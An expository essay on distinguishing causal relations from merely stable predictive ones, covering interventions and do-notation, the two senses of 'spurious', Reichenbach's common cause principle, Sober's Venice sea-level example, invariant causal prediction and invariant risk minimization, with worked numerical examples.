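# Telling causal relations from merely stable predictive ones by intervention and exploration

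## What is the difference between a predictive, a stable and a causal relation?

A barometer reading predicts rain but does not cause it. The reading falls before a storm because air pressure falls, and low pressure also causes the storm. Moving the needle to "rain" by hand does not change the weather. Telling relations like this one from causal relations is an old problem in statistics and the philosophy of causation, and psychologists and machine-learning researchers have since taken it up. The problem is hard because even a long record of readings and rainfall shows only that the two occur together, and the record could be the same if the barometer did cause the rain.

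The *feature* is the quantity used to make a prediction (here the reading, X), and the *target* is the quantity to be predicted (here rain, Y). The *predictive relation* between them is the distribution of the target given the feature, P(Y | X), found by observing the feature without changing it. For example, P(rain | low reading) is the share of low-reading days on which it rains. That share is all a forecaster needs, but someone who wants to change the weather needs to know more.

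### Causal graphs and interventions

Probabilities carry no direction. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, uses Bayes' rule to show that one can always turn round the arrow between two variables without altering their joint or conditional probabilities. Researchers therefore write causal claims in a separate notation. A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's *parents* are its direct causes, and its *descendants* are everything it affects, whether directly or through other variables. With Z for air pressure, the graph of the barometer is

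X ← Z → Y

Pressure is the only parent of both the reading and the rain, and no arrow joins those two. Pressure is a *confounder* here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate without either causing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that what counts as "direct" depends on which variables the graph includes. If cloud is added between pressure and rain, pressure may stop being a parent of rain, but rain is still a descendant of pressure.

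A graph leaves out how strongly, or in what way, one variable depends on another. *Structural equations* fill that in. Each equation gives a variable as a function of its parents and of a noise term, U, which stands for everything the graph omits:

X := f(Z, U_X)

Y := g(Z, U_Y)

The sign := means that the right side of the equation determines the left, but not the reverse. Cho illustrates this with a book on a desk. A harder push moves the book further, but moving the book by some other means doesn't change the push.

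An *intervention* is a change to a variable that comes from outside its usual causes and affects the target only through that variable (the exact conditions are stricter). The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents the simplest kind by replacing the equation for one variable with a fixed value. Pushing the needle to "low" replaces X := f(Z, U_X) with X := low and leaves the equation for rain unchanged. It also removes the arrow from pressure to the reading on the graph. Pearl writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the distribution of the target after such a change, to distinguish it from P(Y | X = x), its distribution when someone merely observes that X has the value x.

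For the barometer, both quantities are averages over the possible pressures:

Seeing: P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(Y | Z = z) · P(Z = z | X = x)

Setting: P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | Z = z) · P(Z = z) = P(Y)

Only the weights differ. A person who sees a low reading learns that the pressure is probably low, so low pressures, with their high chance of rain, get more weight. A person who has just pushed the needle there, without first checking the pressure, learns nothing about the pressure, so the weights stay the same and the sum equals the ordinary chance of rain on any day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the same holds for any two effects of a common cause when the feature does not cause the target.

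One event can strongly predict another without causing it. *Causal Models* gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and has a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each probability is 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines, yet she has a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and about 12% of the days when she doesn't. If she instead decides whether to eat one regardless of her state, the chance of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 either way. Giving up bananas would therefore not reduce her migraines, even though a diary would make bananas look like a serious risk.

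A relation is *causal* when setting the feature by intervention changes the distribution of the target. A *non-causal feature* predicts the target without being one of its causes. It may share a cause with the target, as the barometer does, or it may be an effect of the target. Wet pavements, for example, are good evidence of a shower, but wetting them with a hose does not cause one. A cause can also fail to predict its effect. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows both cases with a toy grammar that generates sentences. A feature of a sentence can correlate with the label even though altering the feature would leave the label unchanged, and a feature can be uncorrelated with the label even though altering it would change the label.

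Many statisticians express these questions in terms of *potential outcomes*, the values the target would take under each possible setting of the feature. The review *Causal Inference* (2025) treats potential outcomes, structural equations and causal graphs as three frameworks for the same subject. Do-notation is enough for the distinctions below.

### Environments and stability

Researchers often cannot intervene, but they may have data from several hospitals, countries or decades, and can check whether a relation looks the same in all of them. An *environment* is a setting or period from which data come and in which some mechanisms may differ from those elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) allows environments to differ in measuring circumstances, location, time, experimental conditions or outside interventions. In a structural equation model, moving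 to a new environment means changing one or more of the equations and keeping the others.

A *stable relation* is a predictive relation that stays the same across a stated set of environments. For a group of features, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, require the distribution of the target given those features to be identical in every environment considered. A group that meets this condition is an *invariant set*.

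The definition says "stated" because nobody can check a claim that a relation is stable unless it names the environments. If the environments are all alike, stability is trivial. Peters and colleagues note that, in this case, with jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped) variables, every subset of the features passes the test, including subsets that contain no cause of the target. If the set instead contains every conceivable distribution of the data, no relation passes, because some of those distributions break any given relation, as Bell and Wang (2024) observe in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*.

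A small model from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much a judgment of stability can depend on the choice of environments. A cause X₁ has variance σ². The target Y is X₁ plus noise, also of variance σ², and a second feature X₂ is an effect of the target, equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. The environments differ only in σ². A regression of Y on X₁ gives a slope of 1 in all of them. A regression of Y on X₂ gives a slope of σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 when σ² is 10 and 0.976 when σ² is 20. A researcher with a few hundred observations from each of those two environments could easily attribute the difference to chance and conclude that both relations are stable. In an environment where σ² is ½, however, the slope on X₂ drops to 0.5.

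(The scatter of Y around X₁ also changes with σ², so strictly only the expected value of the target is stable here. Arjovsky and colleagues ask for no more than that, which is a weaker demand than that of Peters and colleagues.)

### Why stable and causal are separate properties

A relation can be causal or not, and it can be stable or not over a given set of conditions. All four combinations occur.

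| | Stable over the conditions named | Unstable over the conditions named |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | The moon's phase and the range of the tide, from month to month at one harbour | A drug and recovery, across populations that differ in how common a gene is |
| **Non-causal** | The range of the tide and the brightness of the night, from month to month at one harbour | A green background and the label "cow", across photographs from different countries |

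Both examples in the left-hand column come from Bell and Wang. The phase of the moon affects both the tide and the brightness of the night. Nobody can move the moon, but modern accounts of intervention do not require a human to make the change. They concern what would happen to the tide if something changed the phase and disturbed nothing else. The tide and the brightness are related in the same way as the barometer and the rain, and raising the water would not brighten the night. Bell and Wang stress that this relation is still useful, since a model that used night-time brightness to predict the tide might do fairly well.

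Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 20% to 80% in patients who carry a certain gene and has no effect on non-carriers, 20% of whom recover either way. In a population where half the people are carriers, 50% of treated patients recover. Where one person in ten is a carrier, 26% do. The drug causes recovery in both populations, but the relation between drug and recovery differs between them. *Causation and Manipulability* gives the general principle that when causes combine in a non-linear way, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others, so an effect has a definite size only against a given background. Peters and colleagues make the corresponding point about prediction, that an incomplete set of direct causes may not be invariant. When the gene is added to the drug as a second feature, the relation becomes stable, with 80% of treated carriers recovering in both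 populations.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a thought experiment about classifying pictures of cows and camels. In pictures from one country, 80% of the cows stand in green pasture, and in pictures from another, 90% do. A program that learns to label green landscapes "cow" will score well in both countries but fail on a cow at the beach. Painting the background of a camel photograph green does not turn the camel into a cow, so the relation between background and animal is non-causal. Its strength also varies a little between the two countries.

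A stable but non-causal relation is more fragile than it appears in the table, because intervening on the feature creates a new environment. If engineers built a barrage across the harbour mouth and opened it at random, the tide inside would stop predicting the brightness of the night. A non-causal feature can therefore count as stable only over a set of conditions that excludes such interventions. However, a relation that breaks between environments may still be causal, as the drug's is.

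### Two meanings of "spurious"

The literature has a word for misleading relations, "spurious", and uses it in two senses.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that does not reflect a causal relation. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) traces this old distinction through the work of Karl Pearson and G. Udny Yule, who developed the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians have used since. Philosophers use the term in a similar sense. In *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, Patrick Suppes counts as genuine any apparent cause that is not spurious.

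Machine-learning researchers more often call a relation spurious because it does not stay constant. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In *Learning Causal Models Online*, Javed, White and Bengio (2020) call a feature spurious if the expected value of the target, given that feature, changes between distant parts of a learner's experience. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and classified them by the problem each paper described. Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition, while 126 (44%) described a correlation that fails to generalise. Other categories covered features that were irrelevant to the task, that a person would not use, or that did harm, and a paper could belong to several categories. Bell and Wang relied on their own reading to classify the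 papers, but a tenfold difference is too large to be an accident of classification. They also found that papers rarely specify the conditions to which a correlation should generalise.

The two senses of "spurious" agree about the cows but disagree about two of the other three examples. The link between the tide and the brightness of the night is spurious in the statistician's sense but, over ordinary months, not in the other. The drug works, so its link to recovery is not spurious in the statistician's sense. But taken literally, "not constant" would make that link spurious, because the drug's success rate varies between populations.

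Writers switch between the two senses without saying so. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) attributes spurious correlations to confounders and unobserved variables, then infers that shifts in the data affect them "as a result". That does not follow for the tide and the night sky, at least under naturally occurring shifts. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, opens with the statistical sense, then gives a formal definition based on an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label, without mentioning causes. A heading in Cho's lecture notes reads "Stable Correlations are Causal Correlations", which would leave no place in the table for the tide and the night sky.

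In *Generalization, geometry, and causality*, a Harvard lecture, Gershman treats a pasture as a cause of a cow's presence, and the cow's presence as a cause of its appearing in a photograph. He nonetheless concludes that the pasture is not a cause of the cow's appearing in the photograph, since the link fails when the farmer leads the cow to its stable. By the definition above, the pasture is an indirect cause, because if someone sows a field with grass and lets the cows come, more of the photographs will have cows in them. The link fails when the farmer moves the cow because the pasture affects the photograph only through the cow's presence.

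Such slips do little harm where the two senses coincide. They matter when someone concludes that a feature is a cause because it has predicted well everywhere so far, and then tries to change it. Javed and colleagues decline to call their stable features causal, because a learner that explores, by acting to reach conditions its past data do not cover, may later find that those features are spurious too.

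From here on, a *spurious feature* is a non-causal feature whose relation to the target breaks under some condition, even if no one has observed that condition. The drug is causal, so it is not spurious, however much its success rate varies. The barometer reading is spurious even if it has always matched the weather, because moving the needle by hand would break the match. Any non-causal feature that someone could set is spurious for the same reason, so calling a feature spurious is informative only if we also name the condition that breaks the relation.

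## How can a relation hold in all the data and still not be causal?

A barometer could pass every check on past data, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that everywhere it rains on 80% of the days when air pressure is low and on 10% of other days. The pressure is low on 20% of days in a dry climate and on 60% in a wet one. A barometer that never errs reads "low" exactly when the pressure is low, so in both climates it rains on 80% of the days with a low reading. The relation between reading and rain is therefore stable across the two climates.

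If someone holds the needle at "low" every day, however, the chance of rain is just its ordinary rate in each climate:

Dry climate: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

Wet climate: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

Lowering the pressure itself would have raised the chance of rain to 0.8 in either place. The observer could not have detected this difference from the two records. If the barometer never errs, the columns for the reading and the pressure are identical, so any statistical test gives the same result for both, although only the pressure is a cause of rain.

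Real instruments make mistakes. Suppose the barometer gives the wrong reading on 10% of days, whatever the pressure. In the dry climate it reads "low" on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of days, and the pressure really is low on 0.18/0.26 = 69% of those. In the wet climate the corresponding share is 0.54/0.58 = 93%, because false alarms make up a smaller part of the low readings where low pressure is common. The chance of rain given a low reading is therefore

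Dry climate: 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.1 ≈ 0.58

Wet climate: 0.93 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.1 ≈ 0.75

The probability of rain at low pressure is still 0.8 in both climates, so comparing them now shows that the barometer's relation to rain is not causal, without anyone intervening on the barometer. This is harder to detect with a more accurate instrument. If the barometer is wrong on only 1% of days, the probabilities of rain after a low reading are about 0.77 and 0.80. An observer would need roughly 2,700 low-reading days from each climate before that gap reached twice its standard error. In the dry climate, that would take about 35 years of daily records.

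A perfect proxy predicts as well as the thing it tracks under every change except one that separates the two. A barometer still tracks air pressure in a new climate, but not when its needle jams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) notes that if the pressure drops and a faulty barometer fails to register it, a storm is just as likely as if the barometer had worked. Similarly, high HDL cholesterol predicts a lower risk of heart attack, but most drugs that raise HDL have not lowered that risk.

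### Which features can be stable without being causes

Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, worked out where in a causal graph a stable feature can stand. They treat the environment as a variable of its own, E, so that the condition for a feature X to be stable becomes

P(Y | X, E) = P(Y | X)

They call all other predictive features unstable or "spurious", so in their usage a barometer that works in every climate is not spurious. Their classification assumes that none of the features affects the environment, and that stable and unstable features are independent of each other once the target and the environment are known. It has three kinds of stable feature, and a fourth if the data leave out a common cause. With rain as the target, an example of each would be:

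| Position in the graph | Example | When it is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the target | Air pressure | The environment affects rain only through pressure |
| Effect of the target | Wet pavement | The environment has no influence on the pavement, and so none on rain |
| Another cause of such an effect ("spouse") | A street-cleaning lorry | Informative only together with the wet pavement, which it may explain away |
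| Effect of an unrecorded common cause ("sibling") | Barometer reading | The environment does not affect the pressure or the barometer |

Only the first row contains a cause of rain. The condition in the last row is stricter than necessary. The perfect barometer remained stable even though the two climates affected the pressure, because its reading contained exactly the same information as the pressure. The graph alone can't show this stability, because it shows which arrows exist but not how exact the relations are.

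Perhaps the most familiar way this happens is through a common cause that lies too far in the past to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of English words that begin with F, whose Spanish counterparts often begin with P: *foot* and *pie*, *fish* and *pez*, *father* and *padre*. Both sounds descend from one consonant in Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of the two languages. An initial F in English will keep predicting an initial P in Spanish in any word list drawn from the two languages as they stand. But if English speakers began to pronounce *fish* differently, Spanish speakers would not change how they pronounce *pez*.

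By contrast, how well an effect of the target predicts it depends on how common the target is. In the faulty barometer example, the reading is an effect of the target if we are predicting pressure instead of rain. The barometer is equally accurate in both climates, but the probability that the pressure is low when the reading is low is 0.69 in the dry climate and 0.93 in the wet one. The relation would be stable between two places where low pressure is equally common.

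Eastwood and colleagues ran an experiment on artificial data in which neither of the two features caused the target. The target took one of two values with equal probability, and both features were noisy copies of it. The first feature matched the target 75% of the time in every environment. The second matched it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A program trained only for accuracy relied on the second feature and was 9.9% accurate on the test. A program trained with the method from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which favours features whose relation to the target is the same in all training environments, was 74.9% accurate. It correctly found the stable feature, but changing that feature by hand would not have changed the target.

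### Relations that come from how people collect or define the data

A relation can also come from how people collect data. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* lists measurement errors and biased data collection among the sources of misleading features. Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test tumour-detection programs, comes from five hospitals that stain and image tissue differently. Suppose a researcher had data from only one hospital, and its laboratory happened to stain tumour samples darker than healthy ones. Darkness would predict tumours in every image, and would keep doing so as long as the laboratory kept its procedure. But the relation would not be causal, because staining a healthy sample darker would not give the patient a tumour.

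Suppose everyone who labels the images follows a manual with the rule that doubtful samples are labelled as tumours if they are dark. Darkness is then a cause of the label "tumour", but not of the disease. Whether the feature is causal therefore depends on whether the target is the label or the disease. A researcher who cares about the disease but has data only on the label could easily mistake a cause of the label for a cause of the disease.

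The way data is selected can create a relation between unrelated things. Suppose two unrelated illnesses each affect 10% of people, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. Every patient without the first illness must have the second, but only 10% of patients with the first do. Every hospital with this admission rule will show the same pattern if the second illness is equally common in its area. Yet the two illnesses are independent in the whole population, and curing a patient of the first will not bring on the second. As a real case of uneven selection, *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* cites a warning that SARS-CoV-2 datasets came mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom and could mislead researchers about how the virus had spread.

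Finally, a relation can hold in all the data because the two quantities aren't distinct. A dart that hits the inner circle of a board has also landed inside the outer circle, and whoever has typed "Lewis" has typed "Lew". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses both examples and notes that the philosopher David Lewis limited causal claims to distinct events for this reason. Such relations are unusual because no intervention can break them. Warming a room raises its temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit together, and nobody can change one figure separately to see whether it affects the other. The test for a causal relation doesn't apply, since it requires a change that reaches the target *through* the feature. Philosophers have not settled how distinct two events must be for the test to apply. For example, hits on two regions of a dartboard will correlate strongly if the regions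 overlap almost completely, even if neither contains the other.

### Where the inference from constancy to causation fails

People who infer a cause from an unbroken record seldom spell out the argument. In full it might run as follows:

1. In all the data so far, the target has had the same distribution given the feature.
2. So it will have that distribution in new data of the same kind.
3. So it will have that distribution in all conditions, including when someone sets the feature.
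4. The distribution differs between one value of the feature and another.
5. So setting the feature changes the distribution of the target, and the feature is a cause.

The step from 1 to 2 is ordinary induction. It can go wrong, but everyone relies on it, and it holds for the perfect barometer. The last step is also sound. If P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y | X = x) for every x, and both vary with x, then setting X changes the distribution of Y, which is the definition of a causal relation.

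The argument fails between 2 and 3. On every recorded day, the pressure moved the needle, so a day when a hand moves it is not "of the same kind". The prediction for such a day is 0.8, but the true value is 0.24 or 0.52. Adding more days or more climates helps only if the record then includes days when something other than the pressure moved the needle.

An extra premise about what the data contain could repair the argument. In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) propose a theory of why brains and artificial neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways. They hold that stable relations correspond to causal mechanisms under two conditions. The environments must supply many shifts that act like interventions, and the causal structure must be roughly modular, so that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same.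 The barometer's world is modular, but its record lacks shifts that act like interventions.

A few of the missing cases can be enough. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti trained neural networks to predict a variable A from data that also carried traces of B, an effect of A. They mixed ordinary data with interventional data, in which they had set B independently of A. When the task was easy, the networks learned the correct boundary with only 1% interventional data, provided the training procedure kept the two kinds of data in separate batches. With ordinary training, reliance on B became a problem only when ordinary data reached about 99% of the total. In a harder task, where traces of B were easier to learn than those of A, the networks relied on B more, but adding interventional data reduced that reliance. These were small artificial problems, so the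 percentages may not carry over to other data, but the results suggest that a little interventional data can correct a reliance on B that a large amount of ordinary data would not.

### Hume and constant conjunction

The idea that regularity is the mark of causation goes back at least to the philosopher David Hume. He argued in the eighteenth century that we never observe one event producing another, only events of one kind being regularly followed by events of another. He called this *constant conjunction* and said that habit leads us to expect the second event when we see the first.

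A regularity theory that defines causation as constant conjunction, together with closeness in space and order in time, would count the barometer as a cause of the rain. Suppose that rain always followed low pressure, instead of on 80% of days. A fall in a perfect barometer would then come before every storm, in the same place. Philosophers who want to keep a regularity theory have to add a condition that excludes the barometer. The most natural one is that the storm would still have come if the needle had stayed up, which goes beyond what anyone observed.

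Hoover (2006), in *Causality in Economics and Econometrics*, quotes an essay on interest in which Hume stresses the need "to distinguish between a cause and a concomitant effect" and adds that doing so is often useful in public affairs. Hume argued that plentiful money does not cause low interest rates, and that both result from the growth of industry and trade. If he was right, a government could not lower interest by increasing the supply of money, just as moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather.

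### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew a more cautious conclusion from regularities. In *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956, he proposed that "if an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". Hofer-Szabó quotes his example of two lamps that go out at the same moment in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*. We look for a blown fuse rather than assume that both bulbs happened to burn out together.

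In its exact form the principle concerns two events, A and B, that occur together more often than they would by chance:

P(A and B) > P(A) · P(B)

Either one of them causes the other, or they have a common cause C that occurs earlier. C must make each of them more likely, and it must *screen off* A from B. This means that once we know whether C occurred, learning about A tells us nothing more about B:

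P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) · P(B | C), and likewise when C is absent

Air pressure screens off the barometer from the rain. If the pressure is low, the chance of rain is 0.8 whatever the barometer shows.

Reichenbach illustrated the principle with a theatre troupe whose leading actors tend to fall ill on the same nights. The actors eat together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's numerical version, the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, independently of the other. Each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. Even so, on a night when both are ill, the chance that the food was bad is only about 88% (0.064/0.073). The principle supports the claim that some common cause exists, but it doesn't establish that the cause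 operated on a given occasion.

Inferring that a correlation has some causal explanation is a much weaker step than inferring causation from constancy. If a barometer's reading is correlated with rain, then the reading causes the rain, the rain causes the reading, or something else causes both, but the correlation alone doesn't show which. Later researchers extended the idea of screening off into methods for inferring parts of a causal graph from conditional independences. Something can also meet Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns. Suppose a perfect barometer sits next to a faulty one. The perfect barometer's reading screens off the faulty one's from the rain, and a low reading on the perfect barometer makes both rain and a low reading on the faulty one more likely,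 yet it causes neither.

The hospital and dartboard correlations look like exceptions to the principle, since neither comes from one event causing the other or from a common cause that screens the events off from each other. Defenders of the principle can exclude both by applying it only to distinct events and whole populations. A correlation between two quantities that merely rise together is harder to exclude.

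### Sea levels in Venice and the price of bread

The philosopher Elliott Sober observed that both the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have risen over the past few centuries. Sober (2001), in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, argued that any two causally independent processes will be correlated if each has a quantity that keeps increasing. His illustrative figures cover eight years:

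| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.625 |

The sea level is above its average in half of the years, and so is the price of bread. If the two were independent, both would be above average in a quarter of the years, but both are above average in half. Sober thought it implausible that they had a common cause, and concluded that the common cause principle is false.

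One reply is that the table does not contain a correlation in the required sense. San Pedro, in a reassessment also called *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, attributes this view to Hoover, who distinguishes an association in a sample from a correlation between probabilities. Frequencies are a good guide to probabilities when each observation is a fresh draw from the same distribution, as when someone draws balls from an urn and puts them back. Yearly sea levels are not fresh draws, because a high level one year makes a high level likely the next. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Reichenbach's own example has the same feature, since an actor who is ill today will probably be ill tomorrow. If the principle does not apply to data of this kind, it no longer covers many of the cases that made it attractive.

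The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that the correlation is real and attributes it to mixing two periods. In the early years, sea level and bread price are both always below their overall averages, so neither helps predict the other. The same is true of the late years, when both are always above. The correlation appears only when the two periods are pooled. Steel still regards Sober's case as a counterexample, because the pooled correlation has no common cause.

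San Pedro argues that the event "the year is later than average" meets Reichenbach's screening condition, because once we know that the year is late, we know that both quantities are high. But a date is hardly a cause of anything. Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó proved in 1999 that any classical probability model can be extended so that every correlation in a finite set has an event meeting all of Reichenbach's conditions. Such an event can therefore always be constructed mathematically, and finding one is no evidence of a common cause unless it also makes physical sense. San Pedro concludes that the correlation between bread prices and sea levels is "purely formal". It follows from both series rising, so it is not an improbable coincidence and needs no causal explanation.

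This reply saves the principle, but to apply it a researcher must already be able to tell which correlations are improbable coincidences and which come merely from the form of the data, which requires knowing something about how the data arose. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both in the attempts to explain the counterexample away and in the claim that it has no practical consequences. He proposes a version of the principle that is a fallible rule of evidence, so that a correlation gives some reason to suspect a causal connection but other knowledge can outweigh it. Sober relied on such knowledge when he rejected a common cause for bread prices and sea levels as implausible given everything else we believe about the two.

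## What does stability across several environments prove?

Comparing the two climates exposed the faulty barometer but not the perfect one. Peters and colleagues turned such comparisons into a statistical method, *invariant causal prediction*. It takes data from several environments and lists features that should all be parents of the target.

### Invariant causal prediction

The method assumes that no environment alters the mechanism of the target Y. In the structural equation Y := f(parents of Y, U), the function f and the distribution of the noise U must be the same in every environment, and U must be independent of the parents. The equations for other variables may change. If the data include all the parents, the distribution of Y given its parents is then the same in every environment, so the parents form an invariant set.

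Researchers don't need to know what made the environments differ. One could be a controlled experiment and another an accident that disturbed several variables at once. Researchers can also divide a single dataset into environments, provided they divide it by something the target does not affect. If the target is recovery from an illness, they can divide patients by age but not by length of stay. Patients go home when they recover, so within each length-of-stay group even a true cause of recovery may seem to work differently.

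The method has three steps:

1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the target's distribution given those features is the same in every environment, and reject the set if the differences are too large to attribute to chance (at the 5% level, for example).
3. Report the features that belong to every set that passed.

For step 2, one test that Peters and colleagues propose fits a single linear regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the prediction errors have the same average and variance in each environment as in the others.

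The guarantee follows from step 3. The set of true parents is one of the sets on the list, and if it passes, any feature that belongs to every passing set must be a parent. The test wrongly rejects the set of true parents at most 5% of the time, so the probability that the report contains only parents is at least 95%. Twenty features give more than a million sets, but the researcher does not have to correct for that many tests, because only an error on the set of true parents can put a false cause in the report.

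However, the report may leave out some or all of the parents. With a single environment, the empty set passes automatically, and because it has no members, the report is empty. If there is enough data to avoid errors, adding environments can only lengthen the report, because each new environment can eliminate sets but cannot restore them.

A set of features that passes the stability test proves little by itself. A feature is reported because every set without it failed, so the evidence that it is a cause comes from those failures. Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied more when other genes had been knocked out than when they had not, so the empty set failed. After accounting for a second gene's activity, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. This made the second gene a candidate cause, but reporting it as a parent would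 also have required every other set without it to fail.

### An example with two features

A variant of the earlier model from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which X₁ causes the target Y and Y causes X₂, keeps the noise in Y fixed and lets the other two variances change:

X₁ := noise with variance s

Y := X₁ + noise with variance 1

X₂ := Y + noise with variance v

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. The table shows the result of predicting Y from each set of features in three environments, with unlimited data.

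| Features used | Quantity | A: s = 1, v = 1 | B: s = 4, v = 1 | C: s = 1, v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| X₁ | Slope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | Slope | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| X₁ and X₂ | Slopes | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

In environments A and B, the empty set and X₂ alone both fail. X₁ alone passes because its slope is 1 and the error variance is 1 in both environments. X₁ and X₂ together also pass, even though X₂ is an effect of the target. X₁ is the only feature in both passing sets, so the method correctly reports X₁ alone.

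A researcher who instead chose the passing set with the smallest errors would choose both features, because their error variance is 0.5 and that of X₁ alone is 1. In environment C, however, the formula ½X₁ + ½X₂ has an error variance of 1.25, so it predicts worse than X₁ alone. Data from C would have revealed the problem, since the slopes there change to 0.8 and 0.2.

With only A and C, Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set passes and the report would be empty. With only B and C, which differ in the noise of both features, {X₁} is the only set that passes. More generally, Peters and colleagues prove that in linear Gaussian models, two environments are enough to identify every parent if the noise of all the features changes at random between them and the target's mechanism stays the same.

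### Exactly which sets are invariant

Patel (2026) shows in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, under two conditions on the environments, a set of variables is invariant if and only if it contains all of the target's parents and none of its descendants.

*Parent activation* requires every set that is missing a parent to be unstable between at least two of the environments, which excludes sets that are too small. Environments A and C violate this condition because they do not change X₁, so the empty set is stable across them.

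*Descendant activation* requires the same of every set that contains a descendant of the target. A and B violate this requirement because the mechanism that produces X₂ is the same in both, so the set of both features passes.

Even if both conditions hold, an invariant set can contain features that are not parents of the target, Y. Suppose the data also include X₀, which affects Y only through X₁. X₁ screens off X₀ from Y, so X₀ and X₁ together are as stable as X₁ alone. The parents are therefore the smallest of what are usually several invariant sets.

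Parent activation can fail even if someone has intervened on every parent. Peters and colleagues give an example with two causes, which we can call P and Q:

Q := −P + noise

Y := P + Q + noise

Suppose P raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through Q. P has an average of zero, and the noise in Q has the same distribution as P. If an experimenter sets P to 0 in one environment and Q to 0 in another, the distribution of Y doesn't change in either. The empty set of predictors therefore passes the stability test, and the method reports no causes, although P and Q are both causes of Y. Setting Q to any other value would have shifted the average of Y and revealed that it has a cause. Such exact cancellation is rare, but Patel points out that something similar occurs in ordinary models where an effect levels off. If one cause has already pushed the target variable close to its maximum,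 changes in the others hardly affect it.

### How well the tests work

The 95% guarantee holds only if the test in step 2 rejects the true parents no more than 5% of the time. Patel measured this rate on simulated data with ten features and five environments. All the tests were supposed to have a rate of 5%.

| Test | Wrongly rejects the parents (three kinds of mechanism) | Correctly rejects the parents plus a descendant |
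|---|---|---|
| Compares errors among cases with similar predictions | 49%, 50%, 24% | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 100%, 100%, 97% | 100% |
| Compares errors among cases with similar features (Patel's choice) | 6.7%, 6.0%, 8.7% | 28% |

With a false-rejection rate of 49%, the guarantee that the report contains only parents falls from 95% to 51%. The generalised covariance measure, an established test of conditional independence, failed because it has to estimate how likely each environment is given the features. When the environments differ greatly, the features nearly determine which environment a case came from, and that estimate becomes unreliable. This is a problem because such environments are also the most informative.

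Patel's preferred test comes close to 5% but lets most sets that include an effect of the target pass. These errors can't add a false cause to the report as long as the set of parents also passes. But they would mislead a researcher who picked the passing set with the best predictions, just as in environments A and B.

Patel also simulated data with a thousand features, four of them parents. With a sample size of 2,000, the features common to all passing sets included no false causes but, on average, fewer than half of the parents. An ordinary regression method that pooled the environments found all four parents but added six false ones. With a sample size of 1,000, Patel's method reported a false cause in some runs because the test had rejected the true parents. Each sample size had only eight runs, and the older linear version of invariant causal prediction did slightly better than Patel's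 method, so these results support the general approach more than the new test.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction needs a short list of named features. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and the causal relations of interest hold between the things in the picture, not between pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues designed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM) for such data. IRM trains a program to construct new features, rather than select existing ones, so that their relation to the target is the same in every environment.

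The model has two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw data into features, and a classifier w turns those features into a prediction. If R^e is the average error in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment e.

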